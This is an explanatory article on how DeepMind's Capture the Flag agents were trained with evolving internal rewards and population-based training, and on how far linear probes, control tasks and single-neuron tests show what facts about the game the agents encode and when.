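# How behaviours and game knowledge emerge during the training of DeepMind's Capture the Flag and XLand agents

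## How the agents were trained and how their knowledge is measured

Between 2018 and 2021, DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, trained two families of agents to play three-dimensional games from a first-person view. An agent here is a program that receives observations from a game and chooses actions in it. One family played Capture the Flag, a team game, in a modified version of the 1999 video game *Quake III Arena*. The other played in XLand, a simulated world that holds a very large collection of games. DeepMind's researchers gave neither family any tactics, so the agents had to learn their skills in training, and the researchers recorded how this happened. These records help answer three questions: which facts about a game an agent's network encodes at a given point in training, how the agent behaves at that point, and whether the facts appear before the behaviours that seem to need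 them.

The Capture the Flag research documents its agents' knowledge in more detail than the XLand research does. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent called FTW, short for "For The Win". A version of the paper appeared in *Science* in 2019. In a tournament with 40 human players, the FTW agents won more often than the strong human players did.

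### The game and what the agent receives

Each team has a base with a flag in it. A player picks up the opposing team's flag by touching it, and scores a capture by carrying it home and running into their own team's flag. The capture counts only if that home flag is at its base, so a team that has lost its flag cannot score until it gets the flag back. Players can also tag opponents with a gadget they carry. A tagged player drops any flag they are carrying and respawns, or reappears, at their own base after a delay. The dropped flag is called stray. It returns to its base at once if a player from its own team touches it, but an opponent who touches it picks it up and can still try to capture it. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

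The map changes from game to game, so an agent would gain little from memorising one layout. Indoor maps are flat mazes of rooms and corridors, 13 or 17 cells across, with a red base and a blue base. Outdoor maps are hilly and full of rocks and cacti. DeepMind kept 10 of the 1,000 outdoor maps for testing.

The agent received a colour picture of what its player would see, 84 by 84 pixels in size, fifteen times a second. Each time, it chose an action, which the game repeated for four frames, so five minutes of play involved 4,500 decisions. There were 540 possible actions, each combining turning, looking up or down, stepping sideways, moving forwards or backwards, tagging and jumping. Training games were two against two. The agents had no map and no way to talk to a teammate, but the picture included a display of the player's team, shield and flag status. This matters for measuring the agents'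 knowledge because the display showed them some facts about the flags directly.

Besides pixels, the agent receives game points for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag, a teammate capturing a flag, or being tagged while carrying a flag.

### Reinforcement learning and the FTW agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards. A training procedure adjusts the agent's neural network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The resulting rule for choosing actions is called the agent's policy. The procedure gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward *t* steps away by γ to the power *t*. DeepMind set γ to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away, which is less than seven seconds of play, keeps about 37% of its value. A reward at the end of the game adds almost nothing to the value of the agent's first moves.

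A single picture seldom contains enough information for the agent to choose an action. For example, the agent may be facing a wall now but have seen its teammate take a flag some seconds ago. A recurrent network retains traces of earlier observations by using its activity at one step as an input to the next. The activity at one moment is a long list of numbers called the agent's internal state.

The FTW agent has two recurrent networks. The fast one updates at every step. The slow one updates once every τ steps, where τ starts somewhere between 5 and 20, or between a third of a second and 1.3 seconds of play. At each update the slow network takes in the fast network's state and produces a prediction, in the form of a probability distribution, about a small set of numbers *z* that the agent will use over the coming steps. The fast network then produces its own distribution over *z* with the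 newest picture taken into account. The agent draws *z* from the fast network's distribution, and computes from it both its action and its estimate of future reward. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[R_t] - D_{KL}[\,Q \,\|\, P\,]$$

where *R* is future reward, *Q* the fast network's distribution, *P* the slow network's, and the second term a penalty that grows as the two diverge. A departure from the slow prediction has to earn enough reward to pay for itself. This favours actions that hang together over a second or so, and it favours the use of memory. The two networks also share an external memory, to which they can write and from which they can later read. When Jaderberg and colleagues test what an agent knows, they read the activity of the fast and slow networks together and leave the contents of the external memory out.

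Besides reinforcement learning, the agent's training objective included two side tasks, one of which was to predict upcoming reward from a short sequence of observations. Reward follows events such as flag pick-ups, so this task fairly directly encourages the network to represent them. This complicates Jaderberg and colleagues' attribution of the agent's game knowledge purely to reinforcement learning, although nobody trained the agent to answer questions about flags or bases.

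### Two objectives, one inside the other

The natural reward for Capture the Flag is the result, and it does not work. An agent that DeepMind trained against copies of itself on wins and losses alone learned nothing, because one number after 4,500 decisions says too little about which decisions were good. FTW agents therefore turn game points into an internal reward. Each agent has a table with one weight for each of the 13 events, and receives that weight as reward whenever the event occurs. Training then has two levels:

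$$J_{inner} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, w_p(\rho_{p,t})\right] \qquad\qquad J_{outer} = \mathbb{P}(\text{agent } p\text{'s team wins})$$

Here ρ stands for the game points that agent *p* receives at step *t*, and *w* for the agent's table. At the inner level, reinforcement learning changes the network so that it collects more internal reward, with the table held fixed. At the outer level, a slower process changes the table, along with settings such as the learning rate, so that agents who learn from the table win more games. Suppose a table gives a reward of 10 for picking up a flag and 0.1 for capturing it. An agent could collect a lot of internal reward from that table and still lose, and the purpose of the outer level is to remove such tables.

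Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) write in *Capture the Flag*, their account for a general audience, that the agents learn everything from one signal per match, whether their team won. This describes only the outer level. The inner level uses 13 event types, each with a weight. The designers fixed the sign of every weight at the start, positive for the eight events that favour the agent's team and negative for the five that do not. The size of each weight started at a random value between 0.1 and 10 and then changed in steps of 20% up or down, which cannot change its sign. So the designers specified that a capture is good and being tagged is bad, and training determined how much each should count.

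### Elo ratings

The outer level needs an estimate of who would beat whom, and for this DeepMind used Elo ratings, which come from chess. Every player has one number, and the gap between two numbers gives the chance that one player beats the other. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) contains a step-by-step version. Before a match between players *i* and *j*, the expected score of *i* is

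$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}$$

After the match, *i*'s rating changes by a constant *K* times the actual score (1 for a win, ½ for a draw, 0 for a loss) minus the expected score, and *j*'s rating changes by the opposite amount. If *K* = 2 and both players start at 1,000, the winner goes to 1,001 and the loser to 999. The winner gains less than one point if it was the favourite and more if it was the outsider.

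Capture the Flag is played in teams, so Jaderberg and colleagues assume that a team's strength is the sum of its members' ratings. They choose the ratings that make the whole record of match results most likely. If two copies of an agent rated 1,100 play two copies of an agent rated 1,000, the sums differ by 200, and the formula gives the stronger pair a 76% chance of winning. They usually fix the rating of one of the game's scripted bots at 1,000 to make the scale readable. Their 2019 account charts the FTW agents passing the average human's rating after around 100,000 games and that of strong humans after around 180,000, and ending near 1,600.

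How well a rating measures skill depends on the opponents it is based on. Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), who trained simulated footballers at DeepMind with much the same method, point out in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* that a rock-paper-scissors player who always shows rock earns a high Elo rating if many of the opponents show scissors. They found a similar cycle among their own teams, which a single rating per team cannot express. Team A won or drew 59.7% of its games against B, B won or drew 71.1% of its games against C, and C won or drew 65.3% of its games against A.

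### Population-based training

The outer level uses a procedure from an earlier DeepMind paper, *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017). The procedure tunes hyperparameters, the settings that a learning process does not itself learn, without repeating the process many times. It trains many networks at once. Periodically, a network that is doing badly copies the weights and hyperparameters of one that is doing better, changes the hyperparameters slightly, and continues learning. The hyperparameters can therefore change during a single run.

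The Capture the Flag population had 30 agents, each of which began with its own random network, reward table and settings. About 1,920 game processes ran in parallel. To start a game, a process picked a map, drew one agent at random from the population, and then drew three more, favouring those whose estimated chance against the first was close to even. The preference followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one sixth. If an evenly matched agent had weight 1, an agent that the first would beat two times in three had weight 0.61, and one it would almost always beat had about 0.01. The process then assigned the four agents to teams at random. Most games therefore had an uncertain outcome, which gave the agents something to learn from. Every 100 steps, each player's experience went to its agent's learning process, which updated the network once it had 32 of these 100-step stretches.

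Meanwhile, the system periodically compares each agent with another from the population, using their ratings to estimate the result of a match between two copies of one and two copies of the other. If the agent is expected to do badly enough, it copies the other's network, reward table and settings. Each copied value then has a 5% chance of moving up or down by 20%, except τ, for which the system draws a new value. If the 5% applies to each of the 13 reward weights separately, about half of all copies leave the reward table unchanged. The internal rewards therefore evolve gradually. After copying, the agent must play 1,000 games, over 80 hours of game time, before its settings can change again. This period, which Jaderberg and colleagues call the burn-in, gives the agent time to learn under the new settings before the system evaluates them.

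The threshold for copying is ambiguous. Jaderberg and colleagues write that copying happens when an agent's estimated win probability is "less than 70%", and that "the losing agent" then copies the better one. Taken literally, the rule covers two equal agents, each with a 50% chance of winning, and even an agent with a 60% chance. Almost every comparison would end in a copy, and only the burn-in would limit the number of copies. 70% may instead be the win probability the better agent has to reach, so that an agent copies when its rival would beat it at least seven times in ten. Under the team formula, that requires a gap of about 74 rating points. The survey *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) restates the rule as applying to an agent that "cannot win" against another, with 70% as an example, which doesn't settle which reading is correct.

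Other systems use different thresholds, so there is no standard value to assume. Liu and colleagues made an agent eligible for replacement when its expected win rate against another fell below 47%. In *Sample Factory* (2020), which trained eight agents in a different 3D game, an agent copied the best member of the population if its win rate was under half of the best one's. The second reading seems more sensible to attribute to DeepMind, but the preprint's wording does not establish it.

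The difference affects how fast one agent's network can spread through the population. With a burn-in of 1,000 games and a training run of about 450,000, an agent could go through at most about 450 rounds of copying and change. Because networks are copied between agents, the network in one place in the population at 200,000 games may have spent its first 100,000 games in another. Agents from one population share ancestors, so they are not fully independent evidence about the order of learning.

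In their 2017 experiments on other games, Jaderberg and colleagues compared the full procedure with versions that copied only the network weights or only the settings. Copying both worked best. Populations of ten or fewer gave poorer and more variable results. The researchers call the method greedy because it favours the agents that are performing best now, and can discard one that would have improved more slowly but ended up better. The Capture the Flag paper lists this greediness, and the difficulty of keeping a population diverse, among the limitations of the work.

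A full run took two billion steps per agent, or 450,000 games. At five minutes a game, that is a little over four years of uninterrupted play.

### Reading facts from the internal state

To find out what an agent knows, Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as whether the agent has the flag or whether it saw its teammate recently. They asked each question about five points in time, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future (at most 1.3 seconds either way), which makes 200 features. The game engine holds the true answer to every question.

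A linear probe then predicts the answers from the agent's internal state. It is a very simple classifier that multiplies each number in the internal state by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Jaderberg and colleagues fitted one probe for each feature on 4.5 million game situations, without changing the agent. They balanced the fitting so that rare answers counted as much as common ones. They tested each probe on games not used to fit it, keeping all moments of a game together, because two moments a fifteenth of a second apart are nearly identical and a probe fitted on one could easily classify the other.

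The probe is deliberately simple. A large network trained on the agent's internal state might compute a fact that the agent's own network never had. A linear probe can do little more than weight and add its inputs, so if it succeeds, the internal state already contained the fact in a form that is easy to read.

The AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a probe performs. It is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen moment when the fact is true than to a randomly chosen moment when it is false. Suppose a probe for whether the agent's teammate holds the flag scores six moments as follows.

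| Moment | Does the teammate hold the flag? | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.9 |
| B | Yes | 0.7 |
| C | No | 0.6 |
| D | Yes | 0.4 |
| E | No | 0.3 |
| F | No | 0.1 |

Three true moments and three false ones make nine pairs. A and B each outscore all three false moments, which gives six correct pairs. D outscores E and F but not C, which gives two more. Eight of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 89%. Random scores would put half of the pairs in the right order on average, for an AUC of 50%.

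Unlike AUC, accuracy depends on the chosen cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe is right about four of the six moments (67%) and wrong about C and D. Accuracy also misleads when a fact is rare. If the teammate holds the flag in 2% of moments, a probe that always predicts "no" is 98% accurate even though it cannot tell the two cases apart. Its AUC is 50%, because it gives every moment the same score and ties count as half.

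A fact is decodable when a stated method recovers it from the internal state at a stated accuracy. Jaderberg and colleagues use a stronger term, saying that an agent has knowledge of a fact if a linear probe can decode it with "sufficient accuracy", but they don't define "sufficient" with a number. Probe accuracy rises gradually over training, so the point at which an agent starts to know something depends on the threshold the reader chooses. Even an untrained network with random weights passes on some of what is in the picture, including the flag display, and a probe may pick that up. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore also probed an FTW agent before any training, and the gain over that agent is a better guide to what training added than the distance from 50%.

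### Decodable, used, and visible in behaviour

Statements about what an agent "knows" often combine claims that need different evidence. A probe only reads the agent's internal state. It can show that a fact, such as a teammate carrying the flag, is decodable from that state, but even a high AUC does not show that the agent uses the fact. The network may carry the information as a by-product of processing the screen, while the part that selects actions does not depend on it. To show use, an experimenter has to change or erase the trace of the fact inside the network, leave everything else alone, and see whether the agent acts differently.

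The claim that the agent follows its teammate is based on recordings of its games, not on an examination of its network. This behaviour is weak evidence of knowledge, because an agent could follow its teammate by keeping a figure of the right colour in the middle of the screen, without representing who has the flag. So if a fact became decodable from the network at 50,000 games and a related behaviour appeared at 150,000, that would show which came first but not whether the first led to the second.

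The two measurements are not fully independent either. Some of the 200 features concern the near future, such as whether the agent will soon be in the opponent's base. This is hard to predict from any information when the agent wanders at random. Once the agent has learned to head straight for the opposing flag, the answer is easier to predict, so the change in behaviour can itself raise the probe's AUC. Rare events cause a similar problem. If the probe's examples come from the agent's own games, a team that never picks up a flag provides no examples of a teammate holding one, so a probe cannot learn to recognise that situation.

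## When facts about the game become readable in Capture the Flag agents

To find out when game knowledge appears, Jaderberg and colleagues applied their 200 probes to copies of the FTW agent from several points in its 450,000 games of training. They split the recorded games into three groups and tested the probes on each group after fitting them on the other two (three-fold cross-validation).

The study's 4.5 million game situations amount to 1,000 complete games from one player's point of view, at 4,500 decisions a game. They may come from games like those the researchers recorded for a separate analysis of behaviour, in which each agent played 1,000 games against a scripted bot of middling strength. The researchers do not state who played the games these situations came from, and this affects how to interpret the timeline. If each copy of the agent played its own games, the scarcity of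 flag-carrying in early play would itself lower the early scores. If the researchers ran one set of recorded games through every copy, any difference in AUC would come from the networks.

Besides the untrained FTW agent, the study includes a self-play agent for comparison. This agent trained only against copies of itself and was rewarded with the standard *Quake III* points, such as 6 for capturing a flag and 1 for picking one up.

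A chart shows the probe scores, with a column for each of the 40 questions and a row for each network, repeated for each of the five time offsets. The paper's text summarises the chart briefly and gives AUCs for only one feature.

### The order of acquisition

According to that account, the agent first learned about its own base, then the opponent's base, and then picking up the flag. It learned immediately useful facts about the flag before facts about tagging or its teammate's situation. Jaderberg and colleagues do not say how many games any of these steps took.

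Another result in the paper suggests that the sequence was quick. After 45,000 games, a tenth of the way through training, the agent's internal state already encoded whether its teammate was holding the flag, though not yet in a single neuron. If this fact belongs to the late group, much of the sequence took place in the first tenth of training, well before the agents reached an average human's rating at around 100,000 games. When two facts become decodable between the same two saved copies of the agent, the probes cannot show which came first.

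The paper also plots a single curve for the share of game knowledge that is decodable over training, which it describes as the "average scaled" AUC across the 200 features. It does not define the scaling. A natural choice would be

$$s = \frac{\text{AUC} - 50\%}{50\%}$$

which turns guessing into 0 and perfect separation into 100%. On this scale the average rises by ten points if 20 facts go from guessing to perfect separation, and it rises by the same amount if all 200 facts gain five points of AUC. The curve therefore shows how much became decodable but not in which order. It is also unclear whose knowledge the curve describes. The preprint presents it as the development of "the FTW agent", while Jaderberg and colleagues, in their 2019 account, caption it as the progression of a population.

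### Why the untrained network matters

The order in which the agent acquires facts depends on each fact's starting AUC as well as on how fast that AUC rises. The AUCs in this table are hypothetical.

| Games played | "I am in my own base" | "My teammate has the flag" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 81% | 70% |
| 50,000 | 84% | 82% |
| 450,000 | 96% | 90% |

With a threshold of 80%, the agent learns about its base by 10,000 games and about its teammate by 50,000. But the base fact started 28 points ahead, before any training. If learning a fact instead means making half of the total gain from training, the agent learns the teammate fact first, at 10,000 games (70%), and the base fact only after 50,000 (87%).

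Such head starts are likely for facts visible in the picture, since a red wall and a grey wall produce different activity even in an untrained network. The recurrent connections carry some of that activity forward, so traces of the last few pictures may also survive.

In language models, a probe can score almost as well on untrained layers as on trained ones. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied ELMo, a model that represents each word of a sentence as a list of numbers reflecting its context. They fitted linear probes to predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. The probe was right for 96.6% of words using ELMo's second layer, and for 96.3% using a version whose context-processing layers had random weights. The random version still had the advantage of ELMo's trained representations of individual words, whereas no part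 of the untrained FTW agent has been trained.

The head start also varies with the question. When Hewitt and Liang probed for which other word in the sentence each word depends on grammatically, the random version scored 79.9% and ELMo's second layer 84.5%. Correcting the Capture the Flag timeline therefore requires a separate starting value for each of the 200 features, rather than an average. The probe chart includes these values, but they are missing from the written account of the order, so it's hard to tell whether "first learned about its own base" describes a large early gain or a high starting point.

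### What else could produce this order

Jaderberg and colleagues interpret their results as "the spontaneous emergence of these concepts purely through RL-based training" (RL is reinforcement learning). The order, from places to objects to other players, looks like a growing understanding of the game, but several features of the game and the training would also favour it.

One possible reason is how often the agent meets each situation. Players start in their own base and return to it whenever an opponent tags them, so even an agent that moves at random sees its own base in every game. It reaches the opposing base only if it happens to cross the map, and it normally has to get there to pick up the flag. The order of own base, opponent's base and flag pick-up is also the order in which a player encounters them, and almost any learner would have more practice with the earlier ones. Balanced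 fitting of the probes does not remove this effect, because 50 rare moments given the same total weight as a million common ones are still only 50 moments, perhaps from three or four games.

On indoor maps, the red team's base is red and the blue team's is blue, while other rooms are grey and corridors are yellow. The network therefore needs little more than the main colour of the picture to detect that the agent is in a base.

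Whose base it is takes slightly more work. Training games assigned agents to teams at random, so a red room is sometimes the agent's own base and sometimes the opponent's. Let *c* be 1 in a red base and 0 in a blue one, and let *t* be 1 if the agent plays for red and 0 if it plays for blue. The agent is in its own base when *c* and *t* are equal. A linear probe that had only these two numbers would compute a score

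$$s(c,t) = ac + bt + d$$

and would need *s*(1,1) and *s*(0,0) to be high, and *s*(1,0) and *s*(0,1) to be low. But the two high scores add up to *a* + *b* + 2*d*, and so do the two low ones, so no choice of weights works. If the agent played for both teams in the recorded games, a high AUC for "I am in my own base" would mean that the network had already combined colour with team. Random weights may do some of this by accident, which is another reason to check the untrained agent.

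Agents can get facts about flags more simply, from the on-screen display of flag status. The researchers measured how strongly small changes to each pixel affected the agent's outputs, and found that its estimate of future reward was sensitive to parts of the display as well as to flags and other players. In one example, a neuron that encodes whether an opponent is holding a flag responded mainly to the opponents while they had it, and to the display once the flag was back at its base. The display does not appear to include the teammate's position, so an agent has to see its teammate, or remember having seen it, to know where it is. Flag facts may therefore have become readable before most teammate facts because the display made them easier to perceive, regardless of how useful they were in the game.

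The fast recurrent network can also get facts about the game from rewards, because at every step it receives the agent's last reward along with the new picture. The FTW agent's reward table also covers its teammate's actions, so the network receives a reward even when a teammate picks up a flag out of sight. Where the table gives different events different weights, the reward shows which event occurred, and the network only has to retain that information.

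The side task of predicting reward gives the network extra practice with rewarded events, which are rare in play. Half of the task's sequences come from a store of sequences that ended in reward. Each sequence has only three observations, covering a fifth of a second, so the task does little to train the network to remember anything for long.

The agent's reward table changed in a way that matches the order. Early in training, the reward for picking up the opposing flag was large. Later it fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opposing capture doubled. An agent benefits more from representing flags when they provide most of its reward, and more from representing tagging as tagging becomes more valuable. This fits the researchers' description of the early flag facts as "immediately useful". The order may therefore reflect what the agent's rewards favoured at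 each stage, and a population with different reward tables might have learned in a different order.

The other side task, pixel control, trains the network to find actions that change parts of the picture as much as possible. Every agent in the paper trained with both side tasks, so no comparison shows what reinforcement learning alone would have produced. Research on other agents suggests that such objectives can matter a great deal. Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020) trained agents in a 3D world with objectives that involve predicting what comes next, then tested their internal states with simple English questions that did not influence the agents' training. They call predictive training a source of "rich knowledge" of an agent's surroundings. Their objectives demand much more prediction than forecasting the next reward, so the result does not show that the FTW agent's knowledge came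 from its side tasks.

Researchers could test these explanations separately by hiding the display, giving both bases the same colour, or switching off a side task, and then repeating the probes. The paper reports no such experiments. Exposure and colour seem the most likely reasons that agents learn about the bases early, since both apply to every agent from its first game. It is harder to attribute the later learning of facts about the teammate to one cause, because the teammate is often out of sight, absent from the display and less important to early rewards.

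### Past, present and future

Questions about the present test perception when the answer is on the screen. When it is not, as with a teammate behind a wall, they also test memory or inference. Questions about the past seem to test memory, and questions about the future seem to test prediction. The difficulty of these past and future questions depends on how far they are from the present. The paper gives a range of up to 20 "frames" in either direction but does not define the word. If a frame is one agent step, 20 frames last 1.33 seconds. If it is a game frame, 20 frames last 0.33 seconds, which is five decisions because each action lasts four game frames.

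Agent steps seem the more likely meaning. The number of situations in the study fits one record per agent step, and Jaderberg and colleagues say some questions are about the "distant" past, which would be an odd term for the third of a second implied by the other reading. Even if agent steps are meant, the probes test memory over little more than a second of a five-minute game.

The only feature with published scores is "both flags are stray", meaning both lie dropped on the map. The probe reached an AUC of 91% on the FTW agent and 70% on the self-play agent. Jaderberg and colleagues give this as an example of how well the FTW agent encodes the past, which implies that the probe was predicting the flags' state at an earlier time, though they don't specify how much earlier.

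A probe with an AUC of 91% can still be an unreliable detector of rare events. Suppose that both flags are stray in 1% of moments, and that the probe's scores for these moments and for all others follow bell curves of equal width. A cut-off halfway between the centres of the curves would catch about 83% of the moments when both flags are stray, but would also flag about 17% of the others. Because the others are 99 times as common, both flags would be stray in only about one in twenty flagged moments.

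A good score on a question about the past also does not establish memory, because game states last. Suppose that the flags stay stray for ten seconds at a time. If they are stray at one moment, they will still be stray 1.33 seconds later in 87% of cases. A probe that had perfect information about the present but none about the past would then reach an AUC of about 93% on the past question, which is higher than the published figure. A stricter test, which the paper does not describe, would use only moments at which the answer had changed during the interval.

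The structure of the FTW agent may also make past events in the game easier to decode. The slow network's activity stays fixed between updates, so a probe that reads both networks gets the fast network's current state and a summary of the game that may be many steps old. The self-play agent has a single recurrent network, whose state changes at every step. The FTW agent's advantage in memory comes from the network's design rather than from anything the agent learned about flags.

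The FTW agent also trained in a population, unlike the self-play agent, and was the stronger player. Seven of the 13 events carry no reward in the self-play agent's points scheme. These include an opponent picking up the flag and the agent losing a flag it was carrying, both of which can lead to stray flags. DeepMind trained two intermediate agents, one with a population but standard points, and one with a population and evolving rewards but no slow network. Probes on these agents could have shown which difference mattered, but the chart covers neither. The 21-point gap therefore supports the claim that the complete FTW system produced a more readable record of the flags, but it doesn't show which part of the system was responsible. The gap does count against the explanation that the side tasks or the display alone made the fact readable, because the self-play agent had the same side tasks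 and presumably the same display.

Questions about the agent's own future movements are weak tests of prediction, because AUC on them can rise just because the agent plays more purposefully. Whether an opponent will soon take a flag depends much less on the agent, so a rise in AUC on that question would be better evidence that the agent had learned to anticipate the game. The written account does not report results for the two kinds of question separately.

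### What control tasks would add

Probes have since become a common way to study game-playing agents, particularly in chess. But Pálsson and Björnsson note in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* that recent studies have questioned their reliability. One of the main worries is that a probe with enough adjustable weights and examples may memorise associations that the network itself never made.

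Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammatical knowledge doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its label. They subtracted accuracy on the control task from accuracy on the real one and called the difference selectivity. The table compares linear probes with a small neural network, which is a more flexible probe. Two of the control figures, those for the second layer and the random layers, were calculated by subtraction.

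| Probe | What it reads | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | ELMo, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear | ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear | Random layers | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The small neural network matched the linear probe on the real task but learned the random labels almost as well, so its high score is weak evidence about ELMo. This supports DeepMind's choice of linear probes. But the linear probe also learned 71% of the random labels, so using a simple probe is not enough to rule out memorising. The control task also showed that the probe on the random layers relied more on recognising individual words than the probe on the second layer did, even though their real-task accuracy was nearly equal.

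Capture the Flag has no direct equivalent of a vocabulary, because the same situation hardly ever occurs twice. The simplest control would assign each game a random answer and use it for every moment in that game. We would learn nothing new from this, because testing the probes on separate games already prevents this kind of memorising.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) describes a more useful control for sequences, which gives each sequence the full series of answers from another. On a parity task, probes fitted to these shuffled answers stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50%, while probes fitted to the real answers reached at least 99.97%. In Capture the Flag, this control would reveal any help the probes get from timing. Every game begins with both flags at their bases and all players at home, so a probe that detected the start of a game would answer some questions better than chance without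 any information about the flags.

A control closer to Hewitt and Liang's would use combinations of game facts in place of words. The agent can be in its own base, the opponent's base, a corridor or an empty room. Its own flag can be at base, with an opponent or stray, and the opposing flag can be at base, with the agent, with its teammate or stray. That makes 48 combinations. An experimenter could give each one a random "yes" or "no" and train a linear probe to predict these answers. If the probe did almost as well as one trained on "both flags are stray", success on the flag question would be little evidence that the agent represents that fact in particular.

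The meaning of such a result would be open to dispute, however. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats low selectivity as a sign that a probe may have exploited irrelevant features. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gives a reason to be cautious about that reading. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task with random parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. Selectivity would have ranked it as the worst probe in the comparison, but another of the paper's tests had ranked it as the best in this respect. The paper questions the assumption that the network under study contributes nothing when the labels are random. The same problem could arise here, because if an FTW agent represented places and flags clearly, even arbitrary combinations of them would be easier to read. Repeating the control on the untrained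 agent would help. A linear probe with the same number of inputs is equally flexible on both networks, so any difference between the two control scores would have to come from training.

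## From spread-out knowledge to single neurons, and whether the agent uses it

A linear probe reads every unit, or neuron, of the agent's two recurrent networks at once, so its AUC does not show whether one unit carries a fact or many units each carry a little of it. After 45,000 games, Jaderberg and colleagues could decode from many units together whether the agent's teammate was holding the flag. By around 200,000 games, a single unit was enough.

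A fact can be easy to read from a network even if no unit carries much of it. Suppose that each unit's activity follows a bell curve, which moves up by 0.3 standard deviations when the teammate has the flag. One such unit separates the two cases with an AUC of only 58%. If *n* units each shift by *d* standard deviations and otherwise vary independently, a probe that adds them up reaches

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(d\sqrt{n/2}\right)$$

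where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. With 100 units, the AUC is 98%.

The agents' rating passed that of strong humans at around 180,000 games, before the single neuron appeared, so they probably reached that level either with the fact spread over many units or without using it.

Jaderberg and colleagues compare the neuron to concept cells, nerve cells in the human brain that respond to one particular person or object, but do not explain why the fact became concentrated in one place. The type of network may have helped. Both recurrent networks are LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), in which every unit has its own learned gates that control what it keeps and overwrites. A fact that must last several seconds may be easier to protect in one unit with the right gates than in a pattern across many units that also respond to other things.

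### How DeepMind identified selective neurons

The researchers recorded 100 games in which the agent played against Bot 3, a scripted bot of middling strength. This gave them 450,000 moments, each with the activity of every unit and the true answer to the question. They then fitted a decision tree, a classifier that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, and limited it to one question. An example would be whether the activity of unit 37 is above 0.2. The fitting procedure picks the unit and cut-off that divide the moments into the two purest groups, as measured by the Gini impurity of each group:

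$$G = 2p(1-p)$$

Here *p* is the share of moments in the group for which the fact is true. *G* is 0 when the fact is true for all or none of the group's moments, and 0.5 when it is true for half of them. The tree then gives each group the answer that is right for most of its moments. If more than 97% of the 450,000 answers were right, the researchers called the neuron "distinctly selective".

Jaderberg and colleagues found four highly selective neurons in the FTW agent and two in the self-play agent. The facts these neurons track include whether an opponent has the agent's flag, whether the teammate has the opposing flag, and whether the agent is respawning. In their 2019 account, they write that neurons like these "code directly" for game states. The selectivity threshold allows a looser link, since a neuron can meet it and still mismatch the fact for 3% of a game, which is 135 decisions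 or nine seconds of play.

The bigger problem is that raw accuracy misleads for rare facts, as it does with probes. If the teammate holds the flag in 4% of moments (18,000 of the 450,000), a unit that never signals the fact scores 96%, one point short of the threshold. Balanced accuracy avoids this by giving the true and false moments equal weight:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of true moments classified correctly} + \text{share of false moments classified correctly}\right)$$

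The table compares three hypothetical units.

| Unit | True moments signalled | False moments signalled | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 0.1% | 97.1% | 65% |
| C | 95% | 5% | 95% | 95% |

Unit B passes the test although it misses 70% of the moments when the teammate has the flag. Unit C is a much better detector but fails. The tree would answer "no" whether or not C is active, because C is active in 21,600 moments when the teammate doesn't have the flag and only 17,100 when the teammate does. If a network contained both units, the tree would split on C, because the resulting groups have an average impurity of 0.046, against 0.056 for B. The network would then count as having no distinctly selective neuron for this fact, even though B passes on its own.

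The real figures are probably less extreme. The trained FTW agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a team of two humans, so they averaged at least 16 captures. If the teammate made half of those captures and carried the flag for five seconds each time, it held the flag for 40 seconds of a 300-second game, or 13% of the time. A unit that never fired would then score 87%. A unit that scored 97% would have to detect at least 77% of the moments when the teammate held the flag, even if all its errors were misses. Passing the test late in training is therefore informative for this fact.

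Passing the test means much less early in training. When agents hardly ever pick up a flag, the fact is true in under 3% of moments, so any unit passes, even one that never signals. Applied literally, the test would show the neuron appearing at the start of training. Jaderberg and colleagues say it appears at around 200,000 games, so they presumably also relied on their plots of the neurons' activity, which separate the moments when a fact is true from those when it is false.

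The gap between 45,000 and 200,000 games also depends on the difference between the two tests. The probes used balanced fitting and were scored by AUC, with no stated threshold, while the single-neuron test used raw accuracy with a strict threshold. A neuron could have had an AUC of 95% long before it reached 97% accuracy. Measuring the AUC of both the best single neuron and the full probe at every checkpoint would show whether the fact moved into one neuron suddenly or gradually over 150,000 games.

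The comparison of four neurons with two has a similar weakness. The description of the test implies that each agent played its own games against Bot 3. If so, the weaker self-play agent probably held flags less often, so the same threshold set a different standard for each agent.

### Clusters and saliency maps

Jaderberg and colleagues also looked at the whole internal state without choosing a fact in advance. They used t-SNE, which plots each state, a long list of numbers, as a point on a flat map and tries to keep similar states close together. They coloured each point by the combination of flag status, room type and whether the agent was respawning at that moment. Points of the same colour formed clusters. The self-play agent's clusters were less coherent, especially for who had the flags.

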